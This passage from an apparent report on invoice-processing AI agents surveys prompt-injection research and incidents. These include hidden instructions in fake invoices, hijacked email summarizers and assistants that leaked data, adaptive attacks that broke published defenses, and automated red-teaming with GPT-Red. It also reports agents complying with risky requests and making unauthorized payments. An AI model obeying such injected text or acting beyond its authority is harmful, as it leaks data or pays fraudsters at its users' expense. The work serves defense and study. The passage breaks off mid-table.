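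They therefore audited a sample of 200 hits, 20 for each of the ten patterns. A hit is one pair matching one pattern. A pair can match several patterns, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits. Two language models assessed each sampled hit, and then a person decided whether both skills had the capabilities and whether the risk was plausible. The person upheld 39 of the 200. Some patterns were far more common than others among the flagged pairs, so the researchers weighted the results by frequency and estimated that 18.2% of all hits were valid (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

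The 22.25% and the 18.2% thus answer different questions. The first is the share of all pairs that set off the scanner. The second is the share of the scanner's hits that a person would uphold. Neither is the share of pairs that are risky, which the researchers could only project:

- **Point estimate.** If a flagged pair is as likely to be risky as a hit is to be valid, the share is 0.2225 × 0.182, or 4.05% of all pairs. That is about 8,600 pairs.
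- **Upper limit on the same estimate.** An 18.2% share of 78,878 hits is about 14,400 valid hits. Every risky pair has at least one valid hit, so there can be no more risky pairs than valid hits. Dividing by 211,575 gives at most 6.78%.

The true share could also be below 4.05%, because valid hits may cluster in a few pairs that match several patterns. The 6.78% depends on the audit, and rises to about 10% if the calculation uses the top of the confidence interval.

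Even 4% would matter to someone with many skills installed. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so ten skills chosen at random from the 651 would include about two risky pairs on average. Users don't choose skills at random, though, and the study did not measure which ones they install together.

The audit has weaknesses too, because only one person made the final judgments, and that person saw the models' verdicts first. The auditor agreed with the two models in all 159 cases where they agreed with each other, which could mean that the models were accurate or that they influenced the auditor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that finding out would require a second auditor who hasn't seen the models' verdicts.

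The study also measures something different from either checklist. Its "lethal trifecta" pattern consists of using credentials, reading files and sending data over a network. It leaves out exposure to untrusted content, which the researchers treated as part of how an attack arrives, not as a capability of a skill. None of the eight capabilities covers moving money. The 4.05% therefore estimates how often two skills supply the means for a few kinds of computer misuse. It doesn't show how often an agent can both read a stranger's text and make a payment.

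### What the models did with the combinations

Wang and colleagues next tested whether models would act on such combinations. They ran Anthropic's Claude models in a coding agent with its permission checks turned off and recorded the commands the models issued. In the main trials, they put the text of two real skills in the model's instructions and directly asked the model to download a program from the internet and run it.

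Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials, which covered 13 pairs of skills, and also issued the command to run the program in 36 of those trials. A stricter rerun used three of the pairs, with nine trials per model. Haiku issued both commands in every trial, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine.

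The researchers gave six models from other companies the same request without tools, and could therefore record only whether the answers complied. Three of the models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, complied fully in all nine trials, while Qwen3.7-Max complied fully in one. Every model received the same pairs and the same request, so the differences came from the models.

The researchers then kept the request fixed and changed the installed skills, with 18 trials for each arrangement across the six non-Claude models.

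| Skills in the model's instructions | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed, and it was no higher with the risky pair than with two unrelated skills. Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination of skills determines which capabilities an agent can reach, while the model determines whether the agent uses them.

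The control supports the second part of that conclusion better than the first. Its models had no tools, so adding skills could not extend what they could do. In the Claude trials, the agent already had a command line that could download and run programs without any skill. These experiments therefore show that the text of a risky pair does not make a model more willing. An invoice agent's payment tool is different because the model cannot pay anyone without it.

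The requests in the main trials also came from the user, whereas the danger to the invoice agent comes from instructions inside an email. Wang and colleagues ran 44 trials with injected instructions (27 in one batch, 9 with Haiku and 8 with Sonnet), and no model issued a forbidden command in any of them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the trials used only a few fixed attacks, and an attacker who keeps trying new ones might succeed.

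Zhao and colleagues did get injected text to make an agent leak data. They built ten chains of three MCP tools, each with one tool to fetch outside text, one to read private data and one to send data out, and ran each chain ten times in an agent that did not ask for approval. Nine of the chains leaked data, in between one and eight of their ten runs. In the chain that never worked, the tools fetched web pages, read work plans and published the names of music collections. The researchers concluded that it is harder to lead a model through tools that have little to do with one another. If so, reading invoices and paying them is a riskier combination, because one task normally follows the other.

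The model mattered here too. Zhao and colleagues tried one chain with several models and agent programs. The attack succeeded in 45 of 60 trials with DeepSeek-R1 and 53 of 75 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none of 75 with either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four models are from 2025.

### Combinations that change a decision

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects from combining skills than the control in SkillReact did. In its first test, one skill could find something, such as a device or an access setting, and another could act on it. The instructions described an ordinary task and did not tell the agent to chain the skills to cause harm. On average, the agent made the harmful change in 33.6% of trials when it had both skills, 1.4% when it had only the acting skill, and none when it had only the finding skill.

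Much of that contrast comes from the scoring. A trial counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the item the first had found, so a trial with only one skill could hardly count as harmful. The differences between models are more informative. With both skills available, Claude Opus 4.5 never caused the harmful change, while DeepSeek-V4 caused it in 91.5% of trials.

The second test gives stronger evidence because the agent could take the harmful action in both conditions. It was asked to install a harmful skill, either with no introduction or after another skill had given a favorable security review. The five models tested installed the harmful skill in an average of 1.1% of trials without the review and 83.9% with it. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, the most cautious of the five, rose from zero to 25.2%. The review skill's output made the models more likely to use a capability they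 already had.

A third test measured how often ten models approved risky requests in finance, personnel, security and similar areas. They approved 15.7% when the surrounding context was unrelated, 27.0% when it described a related task, and 34.0% when another skill had added a favorable assessment that was explicitly not an authorization. The effect varied widely across models. Kimi-K2's approval rate rose from 47.3% to 88.4%, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly, from 9.5% to 7.3%.

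An invoice agent could make the same mistake if the company added a skill for checking vendors. The model might mistake a finding that a vendor's paperwork looks complete for permission to pay. Xie and colleagues point out that this confusion needs no injected instruction, so it could occur even in a BC agent that never reads a stranger's email.

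## What has happened to agents that read untrusted text and act?

Criminals have begun sending companies fake invoices that contain instructions for AI agents, and researchers have made several working assistants act against their users. No report on these cases describes a confirmed loss from an invoice agent.

An attempt in real mail shows only that a criminal thought the attack worth trying, while a demonstration shows that an attack can work on one system under test conditions. Most of the reports come from companies that sell security for email or agents. These companies can inspect mail and products that outsiders can't, but they benefit when customers worry about the attacks they describe.

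### A fraud aimed at a person and an agent

On October 22, 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed a campaign of fake invoices containing hidden text meant for AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes what Sublime found. Sublime's product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, links to the company's October 26 post on the campaign.

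The senders claimed the target owed about $88,000 to a North American cybersecurity company. They posed as the target's founders or chief executives, made up earlier replies so the email looked like part of a conversation, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They usually wrote to the financial controller, the person who oversees a company's accounts.

A controller who opened the email saw an ordinary fraud. Hidden text in the email was meant to make any agent that read the same mailbox forward it, with the invoice attached, to an address at the target's own company, apparently so that accounts payable would act on it.

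The sink was the agent's ability to forward mail, so the attack needed no payment tool. An invoice forwarded from the controller's mailbox looks as if the controller sent it, so a clerk or an automated system might process it. Nothing checked whether the controller had asked the agent to forward anything.

Limiting the agent to trusted recipients might not have helped, because most companies would count their own accounts department as trusted. Meta's AB version of Email-Bot, which is allowed to write to trusted recipients without review, could have the same gap. Microsoft's advice to use a payables mailbox that vendors can't write to directly could have it too. It assumes that an employee looks at each invoice before forwarding it, but an agent might forward an invoice without anyone checking it.

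Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified it as an injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent reports no case of an agent forwarding the message or of a company paying.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers research by Barracuda, which also sells email security. One of Barracuda's real-world examples was another invoice email, whose hidden text was meant to make a summarizing assistant add a false priority task to change a vendor's payment details. Unlike the invented invoice agent, the assistant could not make that change itself, so the attacker was relying on an employee to read the summary and wire the money. Barracuda recommends that a person approve every payment and every change to a vendor's record.

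### Most injected email has had another target

Until the autumn of 2026, the injected text Sublime saw was mostly meant to fool security filters. In May, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime wrote that attacks on agents that manage mailboxes were "mostly proof of concept". The most common injection they saw was text added to a scam email to make an AI filter judge the email harmless. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that such attempts made up "almost all" of the prompt injection Sublime was seeing in real mail.

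Fake invoices can carry this kind of text too. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes one from September 2025, sent in the name of Booking.com, with hidden instructions for a model to classify the email as benign. The sink in these attacks is the filter's verdict, which determines whether the email reaches a person. A filter is exposed if its verdict depends too heavily on text the attacker wrote. Sublime says it caught its own examples partly through other signals, such as a sender who had never written to the company.

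Sublime calls an attack on a filter "indirect" and an attack on an agent "direct", but both are indirect under NIST's definitions. When Sublime's staff write that indirect injection dominates, they mean attacks on filters.

Bertiger and Wescott give two reasons why attacks on agents were rare. Few mailboxes had agents yet, and developers who build agents know about prompt injection and defend against it, which may have led attackers to change tactics. If the first reason is right, attacks should increase as companies install more agents, but not necessarily if the second is. The October campaign fits the first explanation somewhat better, but one campaign isn't enough to decide between them.

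In *Microsoft*, a news item for the email site SMTPedia, Touil (2026) reports a larger count published by Microsoft, whose Defender software caught almost 10,000 prompt injection attempts by email in four weeks. In July, Microsoft had announced that Defender would quarantine such emails before AI tools could process them.

The total does not show how many of the emails targeted agents that could do anything harmful. Signs of injection can also appear in mail not meant for an agent. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a high-volume phishing campaign that used a trick from prompt injection research to evade detection.

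### A million emails to human staff

Criminals who want a company to pay a false invoice still mostly write to people. Between August 3 and 5, 2026, Microsoft detected more than a million emails in one campaign, 87.7% of them sent to users in the United States. The senders posed as chief executives and other senior managers and asked accounts payable staff to make a bank transfer of nearly $50,000. Each email included a forged invoice from a software supplier and an invented conversation about the purchase between the two companies' executives. Microsoft saw signs that the criminals had used generative AI to create the emails, but it describes no text meant for an AI agent.

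In three days, this one campaign sent about a hundred times as many emails as the number of injection attempts Defender caught in four weeks. The comparison is rough because Defender counts only the injections it recognizes, but the difference is large enough to suggest that attackers still mainly try to deceive people.

An invoice agent would receive the same emails as the staff. The emails contain false claims but no commands to a model, so an agent that ignored every injected instruction could still pay the forged invoice if it accepted it as real. In the invented company, the agent should find that the invoice has no open purchase order and stop. But the rule to stop is only in the model's instructions, so the model has to apply it correctly each time, with the executives' forged approval in its context.

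### Demonstrations on working systems

An agent with no tools beyond reading can still mislead the person who relies on it. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney reports a laboratory test at Forcepoint, a security software company. He connected Microsoft Outlook to a simple program that sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a brief instruction to summarize it. He then prepared two emails about an invoice that looked almost identical to a human reader, but one also contained instructions for the model.

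Gibney summarized each email ten times and set the criteria for success beforehand. All ten summaries of the injected email gave a false date and a false invoice amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. None gave the real deadline, which appeared in all ten summaries of the clean email. Nothing in the false summaries suggested that the email contained conflicting information.

The attack succeeded in all ten of Gibney's runs, but these were close to one run repeated, because he used one message and one model and set the model's randomness to zero to make the output as repeatable as possible. He also deliberately left out all the recommended safeguards. The test shows that an attack of this kind can work completely on an unprotected summarizer, but not how often one would work on a commercial product.

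The source in Gibney's test was the body of the email, and the sink was a person's trust in the summary. Gibney recommends, among other checks, comparing the summary with the email as the person sees it, but nothing in the test did this. John Bambenek, a security consultant whom ReversingLabs quotes on the test, points out that a summarizer lets people act on the summary instead of the message.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant in the app of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The test did not involve email. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, the security firm that ran the test with the bank.

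The testers sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put instructions for the assistant in the transfer description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description along with the transaction records. It then showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Because the assistant could see the customer's account, such a message could include real transaction details.

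bunq already had guardrails, which are filters that look for malicious text. They missed the description because it looked harmless by itself and became dangerous only when the assistant put it in the model's context. The assistant lacked a dependable way to treat a stranger's text as data, and a limit on what it could present to the customer as coming from the bank. Blue41 and bunq discussed removing fields the assistant did not need, restricting links and watching for unusual output, and then confirmed that the bank's changes fixed the problem.

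In the same way, a stranger could reach an agent that only pays approved invoices if the agent reads the company's bank statement to check which payments have gone through.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, that let attackers steal data from a company's own files. Shekhar, the founder of the AI company Robylon, writes in *Prompt Injection via Email* that researchers at Aim Security showed in June 2025 that a single email could make Copilot leak internal data. The user did not have to click a link or open an attachment. According to Hive Security, Copilot read the email during a routine summary, and files from the company's storage and chat services then went to an address the attacker controlled.

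Copilot had all three properties of the lethal trifecta. Nothing reliably kept a stranger's email from influencing what Copilot did with the company's files, or stopped the files from being sent outside the company. The vulnerability scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Shekhar reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and found no evidence that criminals had used it.

*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) reports a similar successful attack on the assistant in Superhuman, an email application. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, one untrusted email made the assistant send an outsider the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical messages. Superhuman limited which outside sites the application could contact, but one of the permitted sites hosts forms that anyone can use to collect data. Superhuman has since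 fixed the problem.

### A test of 63 email agents

The cases so far each concern one product or one message. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, university researchers Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested many agents in the same way. A 2026 revision of the study uses newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker in their tests knows only the victim's email address and can only send mail to it.

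They first ran controlled trials on agents built with four common frameworks, using six models. The attacker had one of four goals:

- steal private mail
- send phishing emails to the victim's contacts
- give the user a false answer
- delete mail or fill the mailbox with unwanted drafts

They tried five messages on all four frameworks for each combination of goal and model, 480 trials in total. The attack succeeded in 353 of them, or 73.5%. Across models, the success rate ranged from 57.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Across goals, it ranged from 67.5% for phishing to 79.2% for false answers.

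Wu and colleagues had written these messages specifically for email agents. Four standard attacks from earlier research succeeded in only 4.6% to 8.1% of trials on the same agents, and the best of the other methods they compared succeeded in 33.1%. A developer who tested an agent only with the standard attacks would have judged it fairly safe.

The model resisted in 76 of the 127 trials where the attack failed, by rejecting the attacker's story, refusing to act or asking for confirmation. In the other 51, the agent carried out only part of the action, used a tool wrongly, did something that didn't meet the criteria for success, or ran into a technical obstacle such as a missing permission.

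The researchers then tested 63 email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. They connected the applications to test mailboxes containing invented private data and tried to make each one send some of it to an account they controlled. They did this with all six models on Gmail, and with GPT-5.2 on ten email services. Every application leaked the data in every combination of model and email service they tested.

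That score is perfect because Wu and colleagues kept sending messages until one worked. On Gmail they needed 696 attempts for 378 successes, so about 54% of attempts succeeded. That is lower than the 76.7% for the same goal in the controlled trials, but each success still took fewer than two emails on average. Their total of 870 tests appears to count the 63 Gmail tests with GPT-5.2 twice, which does not affect the conclusion.

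Of the 63 applications, 57 act without asking the user. The other six require confirmation for sensitive operations, but Wu and colleagues count them as hijacked too. The count therefore doesn't show that all 63 would leak data if a careful user had to approve each message.

Wu and colleagues attribute the successes to the agents' software, which checked that a tool request was well formed and that the agent had permission, but not that the email's claims were true. Four defenses that relied on the model's judgment, by adding warnings to its instructions or marking off the untrusted text, hardly helped, leaving the success rate between 71% and 73%. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls according to its task, reduced the rate to 26.7%.

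The researchers' own prototype stopped all 480 attacks. Before the agent acts on an email's claim, the prototype checks the claim against the email provider's records, then checks whether the action and its recipient fit what the user asked for. The researchers designed this defense for the attack they tested it on, so the result does not show how well it would work against other attacks. The same approach extends easily to invoices, with the company's purchase orders and vendor records used in place of the email provider's records.

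The study also suggests that counts of attacks in real mail may be incomplete, because a count made by a filter leaves out the attacks the filter misses. Four widely downloaded spam and phishing classifiers flagged only 5% to 9% of the researchers' messages, though these were general email classifiers, not Microsoft's or Sublime's products.

Wu and colleagues informed 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk. The problems received 16 entries in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities and were still unfixed when the researchers published. The study shows that outsiders can get email agents to misuse their tools. None of the tests involved a payment, so the study doesn't show how often the same agents would misuse a payment tool protected by ordinary accounting checks.

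### Confirmed losses

None of these reports includes a confirmed loss from an invoice agent. Forcepoint and Blue41 ran controlled tests, Wu and colleagues used their own accounts, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. Sublime, Barracuda and Microsoft describe emails that criminals sent, but a company that filters mail usually can't see whether the recipient paid. Microsoft also gives no losses for the million emails sent to human staff, but that doesn't mean nobody fell for them.

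A loss caused by an agent could also be mistaken for ordinary invoice fraud. The company would find a payment to the wrong account, made by software with permission to make it. The company would need a record of what was in the model's context at the time to learn that an email had steered the agent.

There may also have been few agents through which attackers could steal money. Microsoft's Payables Agent leaves the final posting of an invoice to a person, and Bertiger and Wescott expected attacks on mailbox agents to remain uncommon until such agents were normal. If few companies let an agent pay without approval, we would expect no reported losses even if those agents were easy to deceive.

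## Would a model that resists injected instructions be enough?

A company could leave both tools with one agent and rely on the model to ignore orders from strangers. In Spera's terms, the rule {r, p} → f would then never fire. The agent could still do its whole job, considering the email, the purchase order and the vendor's record together before deciding to pay. The developer also wouldn't need to work out which tools are dangerous in combination, because the model would take orders only from its user, whatever tools it had.

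A model that resists injected instructions would be enough if it resisted reliably and if a stranger could get a payment only by giving it an instruction. Models have become much more resistant in 2026, but a stranger can still get a payment by sending an invoice that contains no instructions to the model.

### Defenses that failed when attackers adapted

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They used adaptive attacks, in which a program or a person tries an attack, looks at the result and revises the attack. The defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had mostly tested against fixed lists of known attacks or general automated attacks that took no account of the defense.

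Two of the defenses change the prompt by marking off trusted text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Of four filters meant to detect malicious text, three failed over 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

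These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. They could spend heavily on computing, and when they attacked a filter, they saw its confidence score after each attempt. A criminal who emails an accounts department usually gets no such feedback. The results show that the defenses can be broken, but not how often a criminal would succeed.

Nasr and colleagues attributed the failure of trained defenses to training on a fixed set of attacks, which teaches a model to resist those attacks and little else. They did not conclude that training is useless, and noted that in image recognition it has produced meaningful robustness, but only when developers generate new attacks against the model while it learns, and only against the kinds of attack they generate.

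### A competition with 464 attackers

People can adapt too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which hundreds of people competed for $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, helped design the scenarios, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis.

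Each scenario began with an agent partway through an ordinary task. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email, and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action, which was always related to its work. In one scenario, the participant had to get an agent that was checking for urgent mail to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

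The participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at least once. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. According to The Decoder, participants in an earlier Gray Swan competition, in spring 2025, also defeated every agent at least once.

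Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess at both. But the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners, so a skilled attacker could do better even without that knowledge. A few months later, OpenAI built an attacker that did much better on the same scenarios.

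### Training against an automated attacker

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained through reinforcement learning to find prompt injections. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and practiced against varied defender models, including OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. A round of training went roughly as follows.

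1. The training software chose an ordinary task, a defender, and a place where an outsider could write, such as an email or a web page. It gave GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send out private data.
2. GPT-Red drafted an attack, tried it on the defender, read the result and revised the draft. It repeated this until it was ready to submit a final version.
3. Automated checks rejected any attack that altered something a real outsider could not reach.
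4. The defender resumed its task with the final attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack reached its goal. The defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

Each defender had to finish its task, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. As the defenders learned, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders. The whole run took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

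GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition's scenarios and succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human participants, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026). It also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. So an attacker who can practice on a good copy of an agent may need little access to the real one.

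OpenAI kept GPT-Red for internal use and included its attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one class of direct attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, which OpenAI had not used for training, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. After the researchers corrected a grading error, none of the human attacks from the competition worked on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports that the model's ordinary capabilities did not decline, which matters for an agent that has to keep paying honest vendors.

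GPT-5.6 did worse on harder tests, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. OpenAI had trained it on the less successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the more successful half for testing. OpenAI had also kept some datasets and one whole type of work, coding with tools, out of training.

The test also favored GPT-5.6 because OpenAI finished training GPT-Red first, then trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. GPT-Red could still revise each attack during the test, but it had never trained against the new model, and an attacker with that training would probably succeed more often. Wallace and colleagues plan to train stronger attackers and write that robustness "remains far from solved". They add that GPT-Red has had less practice with images and with attacks spread over several messages. Both matter to an accounts department, where invoices may arrive as scans and a fraud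 can run through a long exchange of emails.

### Scores for newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model in September, scores both direct and indirect prompt injection. Only indirect injection matters for the invoice agent, but scores for direct injection are usually better, so a buyer needs to know which one a maker is quoting. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's August figures, the Sol version of GPT-5.6 had failure rates of 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones, about 75 times as high.

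| Model | Type of injection | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | OpenAI's GPT-Red attacks | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct | OpenAI's GPT-Red attacks | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | OpenAI's GPT-Red attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect | OpenAI's GPT-Red attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
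| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect | Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Indirect | Anthropic's browser test | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards on | Indirect | Anthropic's browser test | 0.5% |

On OpenAI's own indirect prompt injection tests, Astra failed about one-eighteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's figures, based on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, show a smaller improvement. These attacks were fixed before Astra's release, so by the standard Nasr and colleagues set, even 8.5% may underestimate how often an attacker who adapts to Astra would succeed.

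The Claude figures come from a May 2026 Anthropic system card, as reported by VentureBeat. Without Anthropic's additional safeguards, nearly a third of attempts to hijack the browser agent succeeded, which shows how much can depend on protection outside the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two models newer than Opus 4.8 in November.

The table can't rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, because the tests used different attacks and different kinds of work. Using the same attacker doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and warns that comparisons between makers need caution because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models.

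Google, like OpenAI, does not call the problem solved. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes on behalf of the company's AI security team that indirect injection is not a problem developers solve once and then stop working on.

### What repetition does to a low failure rate

Sending email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

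| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect) | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra, indirect) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

An attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 330 against Astra. That is a real improvement, but a criminal can easily send 330 emails. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts to 1%, a model would have to fail only about once in 100,000 attempts, roughly 200 times less often than Astra did.

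The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Participants in the competition made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If attempts were independent and 0.5% of them succeeded, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 scenarios. Participants succeeded in 13. They did not divide their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios also seem to have been much harder than others. A company whose agent resembles the one in a hard scenario would be safer than the table suggests.

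Dependence can also help the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had fooled, they worked again at least half the time. An attacker who has found one message that works therefore has much better odds than 0.5% when using it again. The message may also work on other models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

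If n attempts have an average success rate of p, the expected number of successes is n × p, whether or not the attempts are independent. A thousand attempts at 0.21% would produce about two successes on average. If the successes cluster, a few companies suffer repeated successful attacks, perhaps from the same email, while most suffer none.

These rates don't measure how often an invoice agent would make a wrongful payment in ordinary use. Every attempt in these tests was an attack, often by someone who knew the agent's situation, whereas most of a company's mail is honest. Wallace and colleagues also tested their models without the other protections that OpenAI's products include. But real attackers can choose the weakest target, and they have longer than three weeks. The rates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but multiplying one by the number of emails in a mailbox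 would not predict losses.

### When the attack is a lie

Part of the difficulty is recognizing an attack. Some companies place filters between an agent and the outside world to separate malicious text from ordinary text. In its March 2026 post on prompt injection as social engineering, OpenAI wrote that these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one amounts to spotting a lie, often without the information needed to check it. OpenAI concluded that developers should limit what an agent can do even when someone has manipulated it.

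ChatGPT combines this approach with training. OpenAI says most known attempts to extract private information fail because the model refuses. When the model complies, a separate mechanism called Safe Url tries to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Safe Url can work even if nobody has recognized the attack, because it checks the outgoing information instead of the text that caused the transfer. A limit on an invoice agent's payments would also work without anyone recognizing the attack.

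GPT-Red appeared four months later, and the drop in failure rates since then strengthens the case for training. There is still reason for limits, because a company that expects even two successful attacks in a thousand has to decide how much damage each one can do. OpenAI says it will keep using layered safeguards and monitoring alongside GPT-Red.

In the same March post, OpenAI wrote that it expects a "maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but that using such a model may not be feasible or cost-effective for every application. Companies that process invoices in bulk have a reason to choose a cheaper model, but in Mellafe Zuvic's tests the cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action about three times as often as the flagship models.

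Evidence is mixed on whether greater capability itself makes a model more resistant. In the competition, the more capable Claude models were harder to fool than the less capable ones. Across all the models, however, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores on an advanced science test and attack success (−0.31, which could easily be chance). Attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Kimi K2, though the two had similar science scores. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that more capable models were not consistently more robust. The developer's training seems to have mattered more, which fits the improvement from GPT-Red.

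Even if OpenAI is right, outperforming a clerk is a lower standard than it may seem, because thousands of companies can run the same model. A message that fools the model at one company has a good chance of fooling it at the others, whereas a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next, since clerks differ.

### An invoice with no instruction to refuse

In one attack that Wallace and colleagues print, the user asked for a schedule for a children's football camp, and the attacker tried to make the document direct parents' fees to the attacker's bank account. GPT-5.1 included the account in the document, while GPT-5.6 identified the payment details as an injection and left them out.

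The bank account that GPT-5.6 found in a search result was out of place there, because the user had not asked for payment details. An invoice, however, normally includes a bank account and a request for money. A forged invoice, like those in the million emails that Microsoft detected in August, can work without diverting the agent from its task of paying invoices.

Training like GPT-Red's rewards a defender for ignoring the attacker's instructions and finishing the user's task. It does not directly address forged data. If the user asked the agent to process new invoices and one of them is forged, the agent could finish the task by paying it.

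A model can also make an unauthorized payment without any injected instruction. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces made deliberately difficult by ambiguous requests, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Astra made an unauthorized transaction in 6.8% of the cases that tested for them, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave Astra a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 4.3%. Each task had a safe way to finish, so a more careful model could have avoided these mistakes.

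A good forgery may fool even a careful model. However intelligent the model is, it can't tell from the email alone whether the company ordered the goods or whether the bank account belongs to the vendor. It would need evidence from a source the sender couldn't edit.

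## Why does restricting either capability break the workflow?

If a model can't distinguish a good forgery from a real invoice, a company can instead limit what the agent reads or what it can pay. The table shows five such limits, each applied separately to the invented invoice agent.

| Restriction | Work lost | Attack left open | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside email | Employees enter every invoice by hand | A forged invoice that fools the employee | Breaks it |
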